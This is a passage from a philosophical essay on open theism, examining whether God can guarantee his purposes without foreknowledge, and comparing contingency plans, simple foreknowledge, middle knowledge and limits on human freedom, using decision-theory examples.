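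The theologian Richard Rice also rejects Boyd's guarantee. He regards failure as theoretically possible but practically remote, yet he writes of "the guaranteed fulfilment of God's purposes". Mullins and Sani cannot see how to make these statements consistent. Rice also holds it practically certain that God's efforts will not end until the purpose succeeds. That is compatible with the risk of failure, because it could be true even if God had to go on trying forever, but a guarantee of fulfilment means that the purpose will succeed.

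Rice's view of how God wins makes the word even harder to defend. According to *Open Theism and Divine Limitations* (Oord, 2020), Rice believes that God will never use coercion to secure an ultimate victory, which is possible only as creatures cooperate. Oord agrees, and adds that God cannot know with certainty whether people will cooperate, or how many will. Rice could keep nearly everything else he says if he called the victory overwhelmingly probable. But then he could tell Ware, who wants to know that God will triumph, only that God almost certainly will. Believers might find this sufficient in practice, but it is less than James and Boyd claimed.

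Rhoda defends open theism against the philosopher T. J. Mawson's charge that its God, despite the best intentions, could "bodge" things up quite badly. Rhoda replies in part that God has resources for managing creation, which can make failure less likely. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks the risk is too large. But it doesn't guarantee success, because careful management can reduce the chance that everyone refuses but doesn't eliminate it.

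Mullins and Sani think open theists have said too little about what this management involves. They look for a model in the molecular systems that living things use to monitor for errors, correct them and provide backups, and they expect God to have similar arrangements for salvation. Backups work well when failures are independent, as the example of the 10,000 people shows. If one messenger fails to persuade Anna, another may succeed. But backups give little protection against a cause that disables them all together. The model is also limited because a cell can repair a damaged molecule without needing consent, but God cannot do the same with a person who refuses friendship.

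Mullins and Sani go further and say that God's contingency plan can rule out dark timelines, because he will intervene whenever history starts to move toward one. This is plausible where something threatens to prevent people from accepting God's offer, since he can remove the threat. If people are simply refusing, he can make the offer clearer or more attractive, but the dark timeline remains possible as long as they are free to refuse.

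God might also make friendship easier to accept. Grössl mentions the view that people don't need to enter into a relationship with God during their earthly lives. It may be enough that they don't reject the grace that will transform their characters after death. Acceptance would then be the default, and each person's chance of ending up as God's friend might be far higher than 0.001. But friendship would require less of the person than open theists usually say it does, and everyone could still reject the grace.

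The risk may also have shrunk or disappeared since creation. If God's purpose is to have at least one friend, he achieves it when the first person accepts his friendship and can no longer turn back, because every possible future then contains that friend. Grössl suggests that God may have known 2,000 years ago that the Church would not become entirely corrupt in any possible future, and that humanity may already have reached a point from which God can guide it toward a good future. A believer could therefore agree that God had no guarantee at creation and still be confident that God has one now. But this guarantee would depend partly on what human beings had done, whereas Boyd wanted one that God had before any human beings existed.

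### Guaranteeing the offer instead

A planner who cannot guarantee someone's consent may be able to guarantee the opportunity to give it. Anna's caller can bring her to her brother's bedside, whether or not she forgives him. Grössl thinks God can likewise aim to make a loving relationship possible for as many people as he can.

If *E* contains every history in which God makes the offer, then histories in which everyone refuses it also count as success. The possibility of universal refusal no longer rules out a winning strategy, and Boyd's God could be certain of success without knowing or limiting anyone's response.

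If God's purpose is to offer people friendship, he could fully achieve it in a history where he had no friends, which would be a strange victory. If he wants friendship itself, the offer is only a means to it, and he fails if everyone refuses. Open theists can reply that being able to decide about God is valuable in itself, whatever people decide. But then they should describe God's purpose as giving people that ability, not as having a people for himself. They could also say that God has two aims, and that he can guarantee the opportunity while hoping for the friendship. This is close to what Sanders believes, and it is more candid than calling the opportunity a victory.

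God also cannot always guarantee the offer of salvation. In Christian belief, God makes it largely through other people. Grössl says that the incarnation itself required the cooperation of Mary and many generations of Israelites before her, so God could not guarantee salvation through Jesus. Free messengers can refuse to deliver an offer, so God can be certain that it will reach everyone only if he can make it without them.

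## What knowing the choices would add

A planner who knew beforehand which messengers would refuse to carry an offer could send others. Yet Boyd holds that a God of unlimited intelligence would gain nothing from foreknowing free choices, because he is already prepared for all of them. Decision theorists test such claims by calculating the value of information, which is how much better a planner can expect to do with a piece of knowledge than without it.

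### Acting before the choice and acting after it

A traveller is about to cross a mountain by one of two paths. She will freely go left with probability 0.6 or right with probability 0.4, and she will need shelter on the way. The planner has materials for one shelter and must finish it before she chooses. Without foresight, the planner does best to build on the left, and succeeds with probability 0.6. A planner who knew her choice in advance, and could act on that knowledge, would always build on the correct path and succeed with probability 1, a gain of 0.4.

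If the planner can put up the shelter after she has chosen, foresight adds nothing, because the plan to build wherever she goes works in both cases. A planner with materials for two shelters doesn't need foresight either.

The general rule is simple. Let *u*(*a*, *c*) be the value of the result when the planner does *a* and the other person chooses *c*, and let *p*(*c*) be the probability of that choice. Without foresight, the planner has to pick one action for all cases, and can expect at most

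max over *a* of Σ *p*(*c*)*u*(*a*, *c*).

With foresight, the planner picks the best action for each choice separately, and can expect

Σ *p*(*c*) max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *c*).

The second amount is never smaller than the first. They are equal only when one action is best whatever the other person chooses. "Build wherever she goes" is such an action, but it is available only to a planner who can wait.

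Boyd is therefore right about responses that God can make after people choose, but wrong about preparations that God must make beforehand and that rule one another out. In those cases, the disadvantage of lacking foreknowledge grows quickly with the number of choices. If ten travellers cross on ten nights, and the planner must build one shelter for each before she sets out, with a 60% chance of choosing the right place each time, the chance of sheltering all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

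Waiting may also cause hardship. If the traveller has to stand in the rain for an hour while the planner builds, she still gets her shelter, but a planner with foresight could have spared her the hour.

A planner who lacks foresight may still know the traveller's character well enough to forecast her choice. Such information helps only if it could change what the planner does. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, whichever way she goes, following it raises the probability of success from 0.6 to 0.8. If it is right only 55% of the time, it doesn't help, because building on the left is the better plan whatever the forecast is.

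Many everyday decisions can't wait. In *The Providential Advantage of Divine Foreknowledge*, Hunt (2009) gives the example of a friend who has promised a lift to the airport. If she isn't going to come, the passenger needs to know while there is still time to order a taxi. Hunt's game of rock-paper-scissors puts God in the same position. God must silently choose first, and he reveals his choice only after Satan has declared. A God who foreknows Satan's declaration wins every round. Hunt puts the chances of a God without foreknowledge at no better than 50%, or perhaps slightly higher because God knows Satan's psychology so well.

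God can refuse to play such games, as Hess pointed out, but if he creates a world at all, he must decide what kind before anyone in it has chosen anything. He can't see how people behave in that world and then replace it with a different one.

### Whether foreknowledge can guide an action

Using simple foreknowledge raises a problem of circularity, even though it seems to be exactly what the shelter-builder needs. In a story by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a man named Osmo finds a book that correctly reports his future. Hunt (1993), in *Divine Providence and Simple Foreknowledge*, adds an episode in which Osmo reads that he will find a winning lottery ticket at the corner of 7th and Elm. He has never walked to work that way, but now he does, and he finds the ticket. He takes the route because of what he read, the book contains the report because he will find the ticket, and he finds the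 ticket because he takes the route.

Many philosophers think such a circle is impossible. The principle behind this view, as Hunt states it, is that a decision cannot depend on a belief that depends on a future event that depends on that same decision. Hunt thinks God can use foreknowledge within this limit. Someone who foresaw that the police would get a warrant on Monday for his arrest could leave the country today, since his leaving does not bring about the warrant.

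Hasker (2009) argues that God could never use simple foreknowledge even in this way. If God bases a decision on his foreknowledge, the foreknowledge must come before the decision in the order of explanation. But his foreknowledge also includes that decision, which he knows about because he makes it, so the decision must come before the foreknowledge. Hunt (2009), in *Contra Hasker*, compares this to arguing that no man can be both a father and a son, because he would have to be born both before and after "that person". But he is born before his child and after his father, who are two different people. Similarly, when God plays rock against Satan's scissors, his decision comes after his knowledge of what Satan will do and before his knowledge of what he himself will do.

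Hasker also thinks that a God who already knows what he will do has nothing left to decide. Defenders of foreknowledge can reply that God ignores this knowledge while he deliberates. Hasker (2024), in *Et Tu, Zimmerman?*, compares such a God to a child playing hide-and-seek who peeks between her fingers. He objects that the knowledge exists even if God isn't using it, so God's future actions are already settled, leaving him no open options. However, this debate assumes, for the sake of argument, that infallible foreknowledge leaves people free. Anyone who grants that Anna can still let the phone ring, although God has always known that she will answer, has no obvious reason to deny God the same freedom.

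Hasker's case is stronger when he turns to causes. In 1940 German troops encircled British and French forces at Dunkirk, and many people credited God with the calm seas and fog that helped most of the trapped troops escape. If God foreknew the encirclement and arranged the weather in advance, the earlier weather would have affected how the troops moved, so the encirclement would depend partly on what God did because he foreknew it. Hunt suggests that God could instead have given the German air force food poisoning by spoiling a consignment of sausage. Hasker replies that rotting sausage gives off gas and heat, and that there is no limit to what small disturbances of the air can lead to. God could be sure of avoiding such a circle only if he acted so far away that no effect could reach the foreseen event in time, even at the speed of light.

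Hunt answers that the details don't matter. God helps the Allies because there is an encirclement, not because a particular sentry is standing in a particular place. This is plausible for an encirclement, which would probably have happened in much the same way whatever the weather, but it is less plausible for a free choice. Suppose God foreknows that the traveller will go left. He knows how she chooses in her actual circumstances, which include any sound of hammering from the shelter he has built. If the hammering makes even a small difference to her situation, nothing guarantees that she would also have gone left without it. God then knows which way she goes only given that he has built the shelter, which is too late to help him decide where to build it.

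Hunt's game avoids the problem because God's silent choice has no effect on Satan. The game therefore refutes the claim that simple foreknowledge could never be useful, which is all Hunt needs it to do. (Robinson (2004), in *Divine providence, simple foreknowledge, and the 'Metaphysical Principle'*, disputes even this, arguing that Hunt's position still allows causal loops.) But most of what a God would want to do for people does affect them, usually before they make their next choice.

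### Foreknowledge in stages

Dean Zimmerman is an open theist and so does not believe in simple foreknowledge, but he has argued that it would be useful to God if it existed. In his main example, as Hasker retells it, God tests Adam and Eve at the same instant in distant parts of the Garden of Eden. God looks ahead to Adam's response and uses it to decide which fruit to offer Eve. He could instead have looked at Eve's response first, but he could not have made each test depend on the other person's response, because that would be circular.

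Smith (2012), in *On Zimmerman's 'The Providential Usefulness of "Simple Foreknowledge"'*, quotes Zimmerman's model of how this might work for the whole of history. The stages follow one another in the order of explanation, not in time:

1. God knows only necessary truths.
2. God decides how the world will begin, up to the first free choices, and then knows what those choices are.
3. God decides what the world will be like up to the next free choices, and then knows those too, and so on to the end.

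Once all the stages are complete, God has one plan for the one history that will happen, and he has it before he acts on any of it. A contingency plan is much larger. If history contained ten free choices in a row, each with two options, the staged plan would need ten responses, one after each choice. A contingency plan would need 2,046, because two situations are possible after the first choice, four after the second, and so on up to 1,024 after the tenth.

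Smith thinks the staged plan gives God more control than open theism allows, because God settles every detail before he begins. But each decision in the plan depends only on choices from earlier stages. When the stages follow the order of time, a God without foreknowledge will have seen the same choices by the time he has to respond, and his contingency plan can include the same ten responses among its 2,046. Foreknowledge then lets God learn the outcome sooner but doesn't improve it. It can improve the outcome only when God uses a choice that hasn't yet been made, as when he looks at Adam's response before settling Eve's test.

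The staged model also doesn't help with the decision to create. God makes that decision at the second stage, before he knows of any free choice, and Zimmerman concludes that simple foreknowledge leaves providence as "risky" as open theism does. Smith suggests that God might nonetheless have created the world partly because he knew that Adam would freely tend the garden. God's knowledge would be a *reason* for creating, and his creating would be a *cause* of Adam's gardening. If reasons and causes are two kinds of explanation, there is no vicious circle.

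Even if Smith is right about this, it doesn't give God a way to choose between worlds. The knowledge that Adam will tend the garden presupposes that God creates Adam and the garden. It doesn't include what Adam, or anyone else, would have done in a world God chose not to create.

### What middle knowledge would add

God would need middle knowledge for that. Even Adams (1991), a critic of Molinism, calls middle knowledge "an immensely powerful resource" for anyone who wants to govern free creatures. Hunt accepts that a God who had it would never need to consult his foreknowledge when making decisions.

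Suppose Anna's caller wants a neighbour to take her the news, but has time to ask him only once, either at home or at work. In each setting, the probability that he would freely agree is 0.7, independent of what he would do in the other. A caller who has to guess succeeds 70% of the time. A caller with middle knowledge picks a setting where he would agree, if there is one, and fails only if he would refuse in both. The probability of that is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so this caller succeeds 91% of the time.

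With five possible settings, success rises to about 99.8%. It never reaches 100%, since the neighbour might be someone who would refuse everywhere.

Time also matters here. If the caller can ask the neighbour at work after he has refused at home, and the first refusal doesn't change his chance of agreeing the second time, then a caller without middle knowledge succeeds 91% of the time, as often as a caller with it, but may face one more refusal.

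Middle knowledge keeps one advantage over persistence. In the 9% of cases where nothing would work, a caller with middle knowledge knows this beforehand and can leave the neighbour alone. Similarly, a Molinist God who found that nobody he could create would freely accept his friendship could decide not to create anyone. If he does create people, he already knows that some will accept. Boyd wanted God to have this certainty at creation, and a contingency plan could not provide it. But the Molinist God has it only after learning which conditionals are true. Until then, nothing guarantees that any world he can create is worth creating.

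Molinists regard this as the main attraction of their view. The philosopher Thomas Flint defends Molinism as the natural result of combining a strong traditional view of providence with libertarian freedom. Hess quotes Craig as saying that knowing only what people *might* do would not give God "the sort of specific providential control described in the Bible".

In *Doctrine of Creation (Part 12)*, a class transcript, Craig explains the complaint that simple foreknowledge comes too late for God to use. A student suggests that God could have a counter-plan, like the host in Jesus's parable who finds other guests when the people he invited refuse to come to his banquet. Craig replies that the parable illustrates middle knowledge, since God knew who would refuse and who would come. But the host can fill his tables without knowing this, as long as enough of the people he invites next accept. He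 would need middle knowledge to be sure in advance that enough would accept, or to avoid preparing a banquet that nobody would attend.

God would do some things whether or not he knew what people would freely choose. The philosopher David Basinger asks whether God can be sure his decisions will have the results he wants, or has to gamble. Hunt wonders why God should need a guarantee before acting. God might give someone an opportunity even if he knew they would turn it down. If he would make the offer either way, knowing the person's response has no value for his decision, just as the forecast that was right 55% of the time had none for the shelter-builder.

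### Whether there is anything to know

Middle knowledge is useful only if there are truths about what people would freely choose in different circumstances. Suppose the caller asks the neighbour at home and never at work. Molinists hold that there is still a truth about whether he would have freely agreed at work. The familiar grounding objection is that nothing makes such a conditional true.

Craig (2006), in *Ducking Friendly Fire*, replies that the objection rests on an untenable theory of truth-makers, the things in the world that make statements true. If critics are instead asking for an explanation of why the neighbour would agree, he thinks libertarian freedom rules out such an explanation for any free choice. Davison, in *Craig on the Grounding Objection to Middle Knowledge*, is not persuaded. He has some sympathy for Molinism but thinks the objection remains a serious obstacle.

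Craig is right that not every truth needs some particular thing to make it true. No object makes "There are no unicorns" true, but its truth still depends on what the world is like, since a unicorn would make it false. The conditional about the neighbour does not seem to depend on what the world is like. Two worlds could match in everything that ever exists or happens, yet he would have agreed at work in one and refused in the other. Molinists have to accept such differences as basic facts, which is not contradictory but is a lot to accept for the sake of the extra control.

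Even if these truths exist, there is still the question of how God could know them. Mooney (2020), in *How God Knows Counterfactuals of Freedom*, says that Molinists have done little to address it, and offers a model based on William Alston's view that God knows things by being directly acquainted with them. The model might explain how God knows the conditionals once they are true, but it doesn't explain what makes them true.

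### Whether a complete plan would take away God's freedom

Craig has also turned the argument against Boyd, accusing him of giving God a kind of middle knowledge that nobody could have. Boyd's chess master knows how he will answer every move. Craig takes this to mean that God knows, before deciding anything, what he himself would do in each situation. In that case, God's responses would be settled before he had any say in them, and he could only carry them out.

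Craig (2011) states the principle behind this charge in *Two Questions on Molinism*, where he answers a reader's questions about Boyd. God does not control what his middle knowledge contains. If it included conditionals about his own choices, he would not control those choices either. Craig concludes that anyone with middle knowledge could have it only of what others would freely do, not of what he himself would freely do.

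Boyd asks why the same reasoning doesn't take away human freedom. If a truth about what God would do removes his freedom when it is in place before he decides, a truth about what Anna would do should remove hers. Craig answers that the truths about Anna are logically prior only to God's decisions, not to *hers*, so they remain within her control. This is reasonable for choices she actually makes, but harder to accept for the call at ten o'clock that never comes, because Anna makes no decision then that could control the truth about it. Hasker has long pressed related challenges, which *Some Puzzles about Molinist Conditionals* (Koons 2022) groups as the "freedom problem" for Molinism.

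Boyd can also answer Craig's charge directly, using an argument from Richard Creel, who held that God's will can be fixed for each possibility. In a passage that *God in Check* quotes, Creel says that God knows every possible situation and so already knows all he needs to choose a suitable response to each. God therefore never has a good reason to put off the decision until something happens. On this view, God knows how he would respond because he has already decided, not because he discovers it.

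Anna's caller, for example, resolves tonight to visit at noon if Anna doesn't answer, and so knows that "if she doesn't answer, I will visit" is true. This knowledge comes from the resolution and doesn't limit the caller's freedom in making it. According to Hess, God likewise decrees his contingency plans when he decrees what to create, and his knowledge of them comes after the decree in the order of explanation. Craig's principle rules out only knowledge that comes before the will, so Boyd can accept it. Molinists can hardly object to God's settling what he would do in other circumstances, since they also say he does this as part of his decision to create.

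A more troubling version of the charge starts from God's goodness. If one response to a situation is clearly the best, a perfectly wise and good God knows this before he decides anything, and could infer that he will choose it. His character then settles his choice, whether he makes it in eternity or at the last moment. This is a puzzle for anyone who thinks God is both perfectly good and free, and planning ahead makes it no worse. Where several responses are equally good, God's decision can still settle which one he gives.

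It remains unclear what God does when the situation arises. A conditional decision might simply take effect when its condition is met. The philosopher Tomis Kapitan thinks instead that the person then makes a second decision, guided by the first. In *Prescience and Providence* (1993), a reply to his critics, Hunt doubts that this view is consistent with Kapitan's belief that nobody can decide to do what they already know they will do.

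Creel can accept the first answer. On his view, God freely decides once, for all cases, and then carries out what he has willed, much as a person freely keeps a promise without reconsidering it. Open theists who want God to decide in conversation with people, as he seems to do with Moses, may prefer Kapitan's answer. But if God can decide differently when the time comes, his earlier plan was only an intention, and its success depends on his not abandoning it for something worse.

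## Which moves leave human choice free

Anna's caller could guarantee that she reaches her brother's bedside by hiring two strong men to carry her there. The plan would work whatever she chose because it would ignore her choice. Unlike a chess player, God makes the rules, so open theists have to say which responses God may use. Each kind of response they rule out may leave God unable to respond well enough to some situations. Grössl, who compares several ways of reducing God's risk, accepts only interventions that leave people's freedom and responsibility intact.

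### Arranging the world beforehand

A planner interferes least with free choice by setting the starting conditions, because nobody exists yet to be forced. Mullins and Sani think that at this stage God chose a universe that would last and also made sure that human beings would be equipped for friendship. Humans can recognise other minds, perhaps with an inborn awareness of God, and they have reason, emotion and empathy. Emotion matters because, on the account Mullins and Sani adopt, to feel an emotion is to perceive the value of something. These capacities rule out histories in which nobody is *able* to accept God's friendship, and they take no choice away from anyone.

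A designer could take away free choice by tuning human emotions so that nobody could help adoring God. Grössl also reports the philosopher John Hick's argument that God must keep an "epistemic distance", leaving his existence uncertain enough for people to be free not to believe in him. If the evidence about evolution pointed plainly to a designer, it would be irrational to deny it. But Hick's argument concerns the freedom to disbelieve, which is different from the freedom to refuse friendship, since Anna can refuse to forgive her brother without doubting that he exists.

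God can also limit how much people decide. Grössl points out that people can freely enter a relationship with God without being free in every important decision. The fewer free choices people make, the fewer histories are possible, which helps God's plan if the histories ruled out are bad. Someone who lacks an option can still choose freely among the others, as long as the limits leave something worth choosing.

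Mortality limits everyone, since even a tyrant can do harm for only one lifetime. Mullins and Sani think death also protects victims. Following Richard Swinburne, they say God lets people suffer for only about eighty years, and they suggest that death prevents suffering so great that it would turn everyone against God.

Such limits work better on individuals than on the course of history. Parents shape their children's characters, so harm can grow over the generations even if each person adds little to it. Grössl thinks God might foresee what people with settled characters will do in the short term, but not how a whole culture will develop. He adds that God could intervene far more often when there were only a few early humans, each with a little freedom, than he can now among billions of people whose choices affect one another.

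### Working through people who agree

Some believers pray that God will use them as his instrument. In doing so, they give him permission to act through them and hand back some of the power he gave up by making them free. Grössl regards acting with such permission as God's safest way to intervene. Grössl suggests that quantum events in the brain may be undetermined and that the brain may amplify them. If so, God could influence a person's thoughts without breaking any law of nature.

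The more such believers there are, and the more influence they have, the more God can do. But this help is least available where people need it most, because a dictator planning a massacre is unlikely to ask God to take over. God also cannot guarantee that people will give him permission, just as he cannot guarantee friendship.

It also matters whether people can withdraw their permission. Suppose Anna prays at eight for God to use her, and at nine God moves her to answer the phone. If she could have changed her mind in between, she is still cooperating when she answers. If her prayer bound her, she chose freely at eight but not at nine, and she answers freely only in the sense that people act freely from a character they formed earlier.

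### Changing what a choice leads to

Suppose Anna lets the phone ring, and an answering machine plays the news aloud in her kitchen. She made her choice, but it did not have the result she expected. God could do this on a larger scale, letting everyone decide freely while making sure that bad decisions did little harm. That way, he could secure almost any end that did not consist of people's free decisions.

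Grössl distinguishes between "non-rigorous" and "rigorous" open theists. The non-rigorous can accept such interference as long as the person does not know about it and never could. The rigorous agree with Kantian philosophers that people govern themselves only if they can accurately predict what their decisions may lead to. On this view, someone who changes the results whenever another person chooses badly is partly in control.

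God could not easily keep frequent interference secret. Suppose each intervention has a 1% chance of being noticed, independently of the others. The chance that nobody has noticed any of them is about 37% after 100 interventions and less than 1% after 500. An omnipotent God might leave no physical trace, but people would still notice if murderers' guns always jammed.

Non-rigorous open theists also find it harder to explain evil. If God can change the effects of wicked choices without making the choices less free, he could have let the two guards decide to blind Zosia and then made them fail.

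A more cautious proposal is that God adjusts chance processes to correct results that nobody intended or could have foreseen. He might steady a car that skids on invisible ice, but not one whose owner neglected the brakes, because Grössl excludes accidents caused by culpable ignorance. Grössl doubts that this gives God enough opportunities, citing William Hasker's judgement that God could almost certainly not intervene often enough to materially change the overall balance of good and evil.

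### Taking freedom back

Boyd denies that God can override a choice he has left someone free to make, whether by stopping the guards as they reached for Zosia or by stopping someone who was about to start a third world war. Suppose God has given someone the power to go "this way", which God approves of, or "that way", which he doesn't. If God then blocked that way, the person would never have had the power to choose between them. Boyd concludes that freedom is irrevocable by definition. Giving someone this power and also preventing its use would be as contradictory as a round triangle, and even an omnipotent being cannot make a contradiction true.

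Boyd applies this to a person's whole life. When God made someone free, he knew every decision that person might ever face, so the gift of freedom covers every decision within its scope. Boyd thinks it therefore makes no sense to ask the painful question of why God allowed the guards to act as they did. We can still ask why the guards did it and why God created free agents.

The argument works for a single choice at a single time. God cannot leave Anna able to let the phone ring at nine and also prevent her from doing so. But he could still take that power away at half past eight. If Anna's brother lends her his car for a week and takes it back on Thursday because she drives badly, she still had the use of it on Monday. Her brother may have broken a promise, but there is no contradiction. To show that freedom is irrevocable for life, Boyd has to add that God decided to give it for life.

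ReKnew's *Six Theses of the Warfare Worldview* (2007) gives another reason. If God could revoke creatures' freedom, they would not be responsible for how they used it and could not fully realise their potential for love.

Even so, Boyd holds that God can sometimes coerce people, because their responsibility is irrevocable only to the extent that they are self-determining. Grössl quotes the passage, which comes from *Satan and the Problem of Evil*. ReKnew describes human freedom as "probational", because God ultimately decides how far it extends and how long it lasts. According to Dallas Theological Seminary's review of the book in DTS Voice, Boyd thinks God keeps a "covenant of non-coercion" with people until they go beyond boundaries known only to him and their free choices have fixed their characters. After that, God may intervene.

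Boyd can say that God lets freedom expire without ever cancelling it, but there is little difference if the expiry depends on how people behave. Suppose Anna's brother says she may have the car until she crashes it. She loses it at the same moment as she would if he had set no condition and took the car back because she crashed it. The difference is that in the first case he made the rule beforehand. A contingency plan consists of rules made beforehand, so Boyd can consistently include some force in God's plan.

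The reviewer objects that God, on Boyd's view, cannot foresee which people will exist, so he would have to set the limits of each person's freedom as history went along, using what he had learned about human nature, and yet he still gives each generation enough freedom to commit genocide. Boyd can answer the point about timing, since God could have decided from the start how much freedom each *possible* person would have. The point about genocide is harder to answer. If God decides how much freedom people have, we can ask why he gave the guards enough to blind a child, and that question is hardly easier than the one Boyd hoped to remove.

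Thomas Jay Oord allows God less power than Boyd does. In *Why I Reject Creation from Nothing*, Oord says God cannot withdraw, withhold or override freedom, because self-giving love comes first in God's nature. Boyd thinks God could have chosen not to give this freedom. On Oord's view, God had no such choice and could not override people's choices even to save humanity from extinction.

### Ending the project

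John Sanders says that God could end the whole project and so stop all sin at once. This would limit how bad history could get, but it would not secure the central purpose. If nobody had yet become God's friend, ending the project would make that failure permanent. A fixed rule for ending it could also be dangerous, because if God would end the world once evil reached a certain level, people who wanted it to end would have a reason to do evil.

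Ending the project would take away everyone's future choices in it. On the Kantian view Grössl describes, even keeping this option in reserve is incompatible with freedom. Frederick Struckmeyer (1971), in *God and Gamesmanship*, says that God is free to destroy what he has made and start again, as in the Flood story, but not to destroy persons. Since the Flood drowns almost everyone, Struckmeyer presumably means that God does not end people's existence altogether. God could then end earthly history and still let people decide about him after death.

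### Back-ups that stop every failure

Mullins and Sani propose that God combines several of these methods, much as living cells combine several ways of correcting errors in copied DNA. Each time a human cell divides, an enzyme copies six billion pairs of DNA letters and makes about 120,000 mistakes. The cell corrects most of them during copying, and other enzymes then repair many of the rest.

Prophets could do a similar job in history. They notice when people are going wrong and correct them, and a successful prophet leaves behind a worshipping community that continues the work. God can send several prophets in case one fails, and he can plan to send more if history starts to go badly. He might also appear in human form. Purgatory or reincarnation would give people further chances to accept his friendship after they die.

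Almost all of these methods inform or invite people, so they make failure less likely without ruling it out. To rule it out, God needs a back-up that works without anyone's cooperation. Mullins and Sani therefore have to choose between a plan of invitations, which people can defeat, and one that prevents every failure but relies on force as a last resort.

God might never have to use the force, but rigorous open theists would still object, because they think people are not truly free if someone can revoke their freedom whenever they misuse it. On this view, even those who accept the first invitation are less free than they seem. A famous example suggests instead that a power to revoke freedom does not reduce it if the power is never used.

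In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt (1969) argues against the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. He imagines that Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not interfere. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will make Jones do it, perhaps with a potion or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, since Black played no part in what happened. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* applies this to John Wilkes Booth. Nobody who holds Booth responsible for killing Lincoln should change their mind on learning that someone was waiting to force him if he had hesitated.

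If Frankfurt is right, revocable freedom is compatible with responsibility, and Boyd loses one of his reasons for thinking that freedom must be irrevocable. Even if God had been ready to stop the guards, a guard who spared Zosia of his own accord would have deserved credit, and one whom God had to stop would have deserved blame for what he tried to do.

However, a back-up like Black's cannot secure everything a planner might want. Frankfurt says that what Jones does is not up to him, but that it is in a way up to him whether he does it on his own. Black can guarantee the action, but not that Jones will do it without interference. Guaranteeing the action would be enough for a God who wanted to prevent a massacre, but not for a God who wanted Anna's friendship, because she has to give that on her own.

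Black also needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other, and adds that the twitch itself need not have been determined. If a sign like this settled what Anna would decide, her decision would not be free in the libertarian sense, though something earlier might be free. If it did not settle her decision, God could not rely on the sign. He could wait until she had decided and then stop her from acting, but by then she would already have refused.

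Freedom involves more than responsibility. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper on the risks of AI, describes a free person as one not subject to another's arbitrary power. A slave whose owner never gives orders is responsible for what he does, but he is still not free. Jones is in a similar position, since he can do what he likes only while Black approves. God's reserve power would be less arbitrary if it followed a rule that people could know, but on Boyd's account only God knows where the boundaries are.

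The purpose of the back-up matters as well. Anna's friendship is compromised if her friend would lock the door to stop her from ending it, but not if the friend would use force only to stop her from destroying the world. Grössl considers giving God a reserve power of the second kind, which God would use to stop a few people from destroying everyone else's freedom. But Grössl says we then have to ask why God does not stop genocides, since that would also limit the freedom of a few to save the freedom of many. One might answer that extinction, unlike genocide, would end God's purpose on earth, but this explains only why God would make preventing extinction his first concern, not why he would let a genocide happen.

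### What people decide when every path ends alike

If God cannot lose, he may not be playing a game at all. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, asks whether any creator can "play a significant game with his own creature". His examples are the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, where the Devil, whom God created, competes with God for human souls. Wiener says only a fool would play against an omnipotent and omniscient God. He concludes that if the conflict is real, God is not absolutely omnipotent and may very well lose.

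Wiener also thinks that a game loses all interest for anyone who knows its complete theory, as noughts and crosses does for us and chess would for an omniscient God. His example of a real contest between a maker and his creation is a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. The program learned from its past games which features of a position mattered most, and after a day or so it could beat Samuel fairly consistently. He had to improve his play before he could win again. Samuel lost partly because he had not foreseen all the habits his program would develop. Boyd's God does not foresee which habits people will develop either, but he has anticipated every habit they *could* develop, so he cannot lose for this reason.

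In his reply to Wiener, Struckmeyer takes a significant game to be one with real gains and losses. He suggests that God would lose something if people frustrated some of his wishes, such as his wish that everyone repent. A player who is certain to win can still lose a lot along the way. Boyd's chess player may have to sacrifice some of her pieces, which in God's case are people.

How much people decide depends on how much the histories that reach the goal differ from one another. Suppose God has guaranteed that all wars will one day end. If people's choices determine whether this takes ten years or ten thousand, they still determine something very important. But if every history that reached the goal were equally good overall, people's choices would not affect how good history was overall.

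Boyd says that God brings as perfect a good out of each evil as he would have if he had allowed the evil for that purpose. But the more completely God makes up for bad choices, the less it matters overall that people made them. If he made up for them entirely, the history in which the guards blinded Zosia would be no worse than one in which they spared her. Boyd would do better to claim only that the result will always be good enough, because people could then still make history much better or worse.

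Wiener adds that nobody can learn to play well without a fixed standard of success. In *Alice in Wonderland*, the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules of croquet, so winning means nothing. Similarly, if God corrected the consequences of all people's bad choices, they could not learn from experience which choices to avoid.

### Whether God is another player

Followers of Thomas Aquinas object that God is not a player in the game. The Dominican House of Studies' *God the Chess Master?* describes God as a grandmaster who responds to an amateur's moves to help him win. It rejects the comparison because God's will moves us in every free act, so he does not wait for us to move. Aquinas explains in *Of Free-will*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, that free people move themselves to act but do not have to be the first cause of their own movement. Just as God moves natural things without making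 what they do unnatural, he moves people's wills without making what they do involuntary.

According to *Introduction to the Problem of Free Will and Divine Causality*, Dominicans and Jesuits agreed that God and a creature produce an effect by a single action, using different powers. When Anna answers the phone, God and Anna each cause the whole of her action, rather than each doing part of the work like two people carrying a table.

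If God can move the will in this way without making it less free, he can do more than invite Anna to accept his friendship. He can cause her from within to accept it freely, without forcing her, and he could do the same for everyone. Grant, in *Free Will and God's Universal Causality*, argues that a human act can have both God and the person as its sources and still meet the standard conditions for libertarian freedom. Turner and Wessling (2021), in *W. Matthews Grant on Human Free Will, and Divine Universal Causation*, call this a "non-competitivist" model because God's causing an act does not compete with our causing it. The Dominican philosopher James Dominic Rooney argues that even theories on which God causes free actions directly are libertarian in the same sense as Grant's.

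Most libertarians disagree. Rooney quotes Alvin Plantinga, who holds that if people are free with respect to an action, God does not cause them to do it. Wessling (2023), in *W. Matthews Grant's Dual Sources Account and Ultimate Responsibility*, gives the usual reason, that people are not truly accountable for an act if the sufficient reason for it lies outside their control. Suppose God causes Anna to answer the phone. If she could still let it ring, God has no guarantee that she will answer. If she could not, and she has no control over what God causes, something outside her control has settled what she does.

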